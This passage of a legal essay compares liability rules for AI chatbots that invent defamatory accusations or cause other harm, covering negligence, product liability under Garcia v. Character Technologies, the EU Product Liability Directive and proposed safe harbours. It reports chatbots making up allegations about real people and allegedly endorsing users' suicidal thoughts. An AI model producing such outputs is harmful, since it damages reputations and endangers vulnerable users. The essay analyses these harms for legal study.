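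The filter will also block some harmless answers and miss some accusations. Volokh accepts this because the law would require only reasonable steps. He would make the company prove that adequate filtering is impossible, which he doubts it could do. The error rates of current filters partly support him, because a filter that first checks for the physiotherapist's name would wrongly block only a few answers. He is also not worried about users who deliberately get around the filter, because they will probably realize that the result is unreliable.

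More seriously, the duty starts only when someone complains. The physiotherapist would get nothing for patients she lost before she complained, and she might never learn about accusations made in other people's private chats.

### Negligence in design and testing

Under a negligence rule, she could recover for the first false answer too, if the provider had failed to take a reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for holding developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) liable, because it is general and flexible enough for a new technology. Ramakrishnan's article is about serious physical injury, but Volokh makes a similar case for defamation.

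In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh suggests several precautions. The company could check that any quotation in an answer really exists, or have the model stop using quotation marks outside fiction. It could also make the model recheck any answer that accuses someone of misconduct. When Volokh asked GPT-4 for ten American law professors with criminal convictions, it named two and wrote that one of them had faced allegations of plagiarism. He asked for more detail, and it apologized and said there had been no such allegations. An automatic second check might have caught the mistake before he saw it. But one exchange with a 2023 model is little evidence of how well this works, and a model can also withdraw a true statement.

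Volokh also points out that OpenAI's 100-page technical report on GPT-4 discussed many kinds of harmful output but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. A court can treat a manufacturer's failure to consider a risk as evidence against the manufacturer.

Every language model makes some mistakes, so a false answer doesn't prove that the developer was careless. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if:

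*B* < *P* × *L*

- *B* is the burden of the precaution.
- *P* is the probability that it would prevent a harm.
- *L* is the size of that harm.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 answers that accuse a named person is false and causes an average loss of $500. Rechecking an answer costs 0.2 cents and catches half of the false ones, so *P* is 1 in 20,000 per answer and *P* × *L* is 2.5 cents. Because that exceeds the cost of the check, a provider that skips it looks careless. But suppose the check also removes 0.5% of the true answers, and each removal deprives the public of information worth $5. That raises the burden to about 2.7 cents, which is more than *P* × *L*, so skipping the check is reasonable. A court would struggle to put a price on lost information, but if it ignored over-blocking, it would find providers careless too often.

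The US Constitution also limits this rule. Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that free-speech protection probably covers AI output, with established exceptions such as defamation. Public figures would therefore still have to prove actual malice, and it probably isn't enough that a company knows in general that its model sometimes makes things up. Private individuals can rely on negligence, but they generally have to prove actual harm if the statement concerns a public matter.

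Proving harm may be the hardest part. In a review of Volokh's article for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss each other's work, John Goldberg thinks a private individual would have a strong claim if they could prove that an employer rejected their job application because of a false AI answer. Someone who only hears about a chatbot's false accusation from a friend, and doesn't know who else has seen it, would find it hard to prove damage. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* reports that most American defamation suits over chatbots have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often before any substantive ruling.

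Volokh acknowledges in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that allowing these claims will also lead to many unsound ones. Some of those should fail because plaintiffs must prove both fault and harm, but the provider still has to pay its lawyers.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. An article by the legal scholar Nina Brown, discussed in another Jotwell review, applies product liability to defamation by chatbots. A court would first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

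The leading American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities and others. She sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, so the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true.

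Florida's highest court has adopted a definition of product liability that gives objects such as cars, water heaters and chairs as examples. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. In an earlier case, a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and a court held that the game was not a product because the alleged harm came from its ideas. But in 2022 a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver.

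The court in *Garcia* followed this distinction, holding that Character.AI is a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about both. Her design complaints included characters that imitated human mannerisms and the lack of age checks. The court allowed these claims to continue because she alleged that the harmful conversations would have been impossible without the app's design.

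The physiotherapist could use that last point to argue that the false accusation was possible only because the provider had left out a fact check. The provider would answer that she is complaining about the accusation itself, which is expression. If a court accepted her argument, almost any harmful sentence could count as a design defect, and the distinction between design and expression would mean very little. *Garcia* doesn't settle this, because the harm there was a death, not damage to reputation.

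The court also did not decide whether free-speech law protects a chatbot's output, saying only that it was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. FIRE, a free-speech group, criticizes this analysis as cursory in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Even if a later court holds that chatbot output is speech, the exception for defamation would remain.

Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026, as McGuireWoods reports in *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026), so no appeals court will review the ruling. Later cases have mostly produced procedural decisions:

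- In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts. Putting the cases before one court does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.
- In April a federal judge in California refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI while a related state case continued. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the suit includes both strict liability and negligence claims.
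- OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability* goes too far in claiming that courts already treat AI as a product subject to strict liability. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* more accurately says that courts have not adopted a general theory of when AI is defective.

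Congress could settle the question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are calling for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, but they are mainly concerned with cyberattacks.

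Even if a chatbot counts as a product, the victim has to prove that it is defective. A bottle that explodes because of a flaw in the glass has a manufacturing defect, and its maker is liable however careful it was. A false answer is not that kind of defect, because every copy of the model has the same parameters and errors are a normal result of how it works. The victim would probably have to show a design defect, which in many American states means identifying a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. McGuireWoods asks whether a "safer" design might be a less effective one.

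A plaintiff could reply by comparing two versions of the same chatbot, one that rechecks its answers and one that doesn't. If rechecking reduced false accusations from 1 in 1,000 answers to 1 in 4,000 and the chatbot remained almost as useful, that would be good evidence that the version without rechecking was defective. But the court would be weighing much the same trade-offs as in a negligence case, so "strict" liability would help the plaintiff less than it sounds.

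### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU law is clearer on the question about products. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Its explanatory recitals treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A manufacturer can remain responsible for problems that arise after the sale if it still controls the product, for example through software updates.

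None of this helps the physiotherapist much, because the directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

Damage to reputation is not on the list. The recitals also say that purely economic loss and violations of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability, so she couldn't claim for lost patients. If the accusation caused diagnosed depression, she might try to claim for that, but the provider would point to another recital, which says that information is not a product.

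She can still sue under national defamation law, because the directive doesn't affect other kinds of claim. The GDPR also gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a violation of its rules, including non-material damage such as distress. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in other cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Separate duties along the supply chain

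So far each rule has mainly concerned one company. The "AI harbour" that Lin and Guan propose would instead give each company in the supply chain its own conditions for immunity from copyright claims over a model's output:

- Data suppliers would disclose where their data came from.
- Developers would curate the training data, reduce memorization and watermark the output.
- Deployers would filter answers, handle complaints and act against users who repeatedly infringe copyright.

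A new government "AI Division" would administer the scheme. Lin and Guan based it on American law, but hope the EU, the UK and Hong Kong can adapt it.

The proposal assigns each task to a company that can perform it. A data supplier can't filter a chatbot's answers, and the small health company with the clinic finder can't reduce memorization in a model that another company trained. If a company failed to meet its conditions, the victim would still have to prove an ordinary claim against it.

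A company can also meet every condition of a safe harbour and still cause harm. For instance, reducing memorization doesn't stop a model from inventing a criminal conviction. Section 512 partly deals with this problem by letting courts issue limited injunctions against services that are immune from damages. An AI safe harbour could do the same, so that the physiotherapist could at least get an order to block the accusation.

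Complaint handling would also bring back the problem of false notices if a deployer risked losing its immunity whenever it rejected a complaint. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by requiring evidence with each complaint and protecting a deployer that rejects one after a reasonable check. The policy on repeat infringers also needs care, because a user who asks about back pain and gets two pages of a copyrighted guide has done nothing wrong.

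Anderson points out that the older American copyright rules could reward a developer for giving up control. A developer that sold a model and had nothing more to do with its users could argue that it had only supplied a general-purpose tool, like a video recorder. A developer that kept a relationship with its users, and could therefore install better safeguards, was more exposed to liability for what they did. Anderson would instead ask whether the developer had rejected a reasonable alternative design or process, such as filtering, adversarial testing or letting outside researchers examine the model. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*, Congress would probably have to pass a law to create such a test for contributory infringement.

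*Garcia* suggests how a court might treat a developer whose model is used in another company's product. Garcia claimed that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. The court said that it wouldn't be enough for Character.AI to have used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own AI technology and essential computing services, and the court let the claim against Google continue.

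A developer that publishes an open-weight model supplies part of the health company's chatbot rather than just describing a technique. The physiotherapist could argue that the model was defective when the developer released it. She would have more trouble showing that the developer took part in integrating it, because the developer may never have heard of the health company.

The court in *Garcia* also held that a company owes a duty of care if it creates a foreseeable risk that it can control. A developer controls the training and testing of an open-weight model before release, but not the answers that other companies' products give afterward. This supports requiring the developer to test the model before release and to warn known customers about serious faults. The health company controls its own chatbot, so it is the obvious company to receive her complaint about a particular answer.

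The EU's product directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that puts such software into a commercial product is responsible for the product, including any defect in the software. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to a large company that gives away a model for commercial reasons and restricts its use. The question makes little difference to the physiotherapist, because the directive doesn't cover harm to her reputation.

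### Immunity for the provider

The argument for protecting providers is that even an unreliable answer can be useful. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* describes AI output as a valuable first step in a user's research and calls this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity. On this view, the user should check an accusation before acting on it, and anyone who spreads it without checking should be responsible.

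Volokh does not accept the argument in the end. According to Goldberg's Jotwell review, he compares it to the legal protection that many places give people who report suspected child abuse in good faith. Officials who receive such a report know they have to investigate it, but people who ask a chatbot about a physiotherapist often won't check the answer and may choose someone else.

Making the user responsible works best when the user wanted the false claim. James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law*, from a think tank in Florida, gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to invent a scandal about a named person. The institute would treat that user as the speaker. It would not give providers complete immunity, however. A provider would lose the protection of section 230 if all of these conditions held:

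- The model made a specific factual allegation that nobody could reasonably trace to a source.
- The user did not ask for the allegation or supply it.
- The victim sent a notice with the exact prompt and answer, and an explanation.
- The allegation caused actual harm.
- The provider did not correct or reduce the problem within a reasonable time.

This is close to notice and blocking, but the victim would have to prove more. The physiotherapist may not know the exact prompt, since her patient typed it. A less demanding version could accept a prompt that produces the same claim in a different form. The first condition would also protect a provider whose model repeated the anonymous blogger's accusation, because the institute thinks the victim should generally pursue the original speaker. She could not do that if nobody could identify the blogger.

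Section 230 is also an obstacle to liability for republishing in the United States, because it protects users of online services as well as the services themselves. In 2006 California's Supreme Court held that it protected a woman who had reposted someone else's allegedly defamatory article. If the law treats the chatbot's text as information from another content provider, a patient who pastes it into a forum could claim the same protection. Congress would then have to amend section 230 to make the patient liable.

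Goldberg nevertheless thinks Congress might protect AI companies, as it protected internet services in the 1990s when they faced only a slight threat of liability. He worries more that victims will have too few claims than that companies will face too many.

### Four complaints under each rule

The next table applies the rules to four complaints. We assume that lawmakers extend the AI harbour from copyright to defamation, and extend notice and blocking from defamation to copyright. Otherwise, several cells would be empty.

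| Rule | Reproduced song lyrics | False accusation | True but old conviction | False claim from a small company's open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and blocking | Stops later copies well, because the wording is fixed | Stops most repeats, but pays nothing for earlier harm | No duty, because the claim is true | The small company must block it, but other users of the model need not |
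| Negligence | Adds little, because direct copyright infringement doesn't require carelessness | Covers the first answer if a reasonable precaution would have prevented it | No claim for the truth alone | Either company may be liable for its own carelessness |
| Product liability | Poor fit | Uncertain in the US and outside the EU directive | Poor fit | As for other false accusations, with a possible US claim against the developer as a component maker |
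| AI harbour | Best fit, with duties before any complaint | Helps only if the conditions cover invented claims | No duty without a separate privacy right | Divides the duties, but the small company may struggle to meet its own |
| Immunity for the provider | The owner can sue only the user | Usually nobody to sue after an innocent question | Nobody to sue | Usually nobody to sue |

One rule may not suit every kind of harm. A music publisher can give the developer the exact lyrics in advance, so a duty to filter them before any complaint is realistic. The provider can't list every false accusation its model might invent, so a duty to block a particular one has to wait for a notice. The provider can still test how often the model accuses people without a source.

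None of the rules helps the carpenter, because the chatbot's statement about his theft conviction is true. If he lived in the United States, he might sue for the publication of private facts. But in 1975 the Supreme Court held that states cannot punish the accurate publication of information from public court records, which would probably defeat his claim if the conviction came from such a record. In France he can still rely on the right to erasure. A provider could carry out his request with the same filter that blocks false claims, but it would first have to weigh his privacy against the public's interest in knowing about the conviction.

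For the false claim from the small company's model, speed probably matters more than who is sued. The health company can block the accusation in its own chatbot as soon as the physiotherapist writes to it. It could also forward her complaint to the developer, which might find the same fault in the original model and correct it in the next release. The health company is closest to her patients but would have little reason to act if only the developer were liable, while holding only the health company liable would give the developer little reason to test its next model for false accusations before publishing it.
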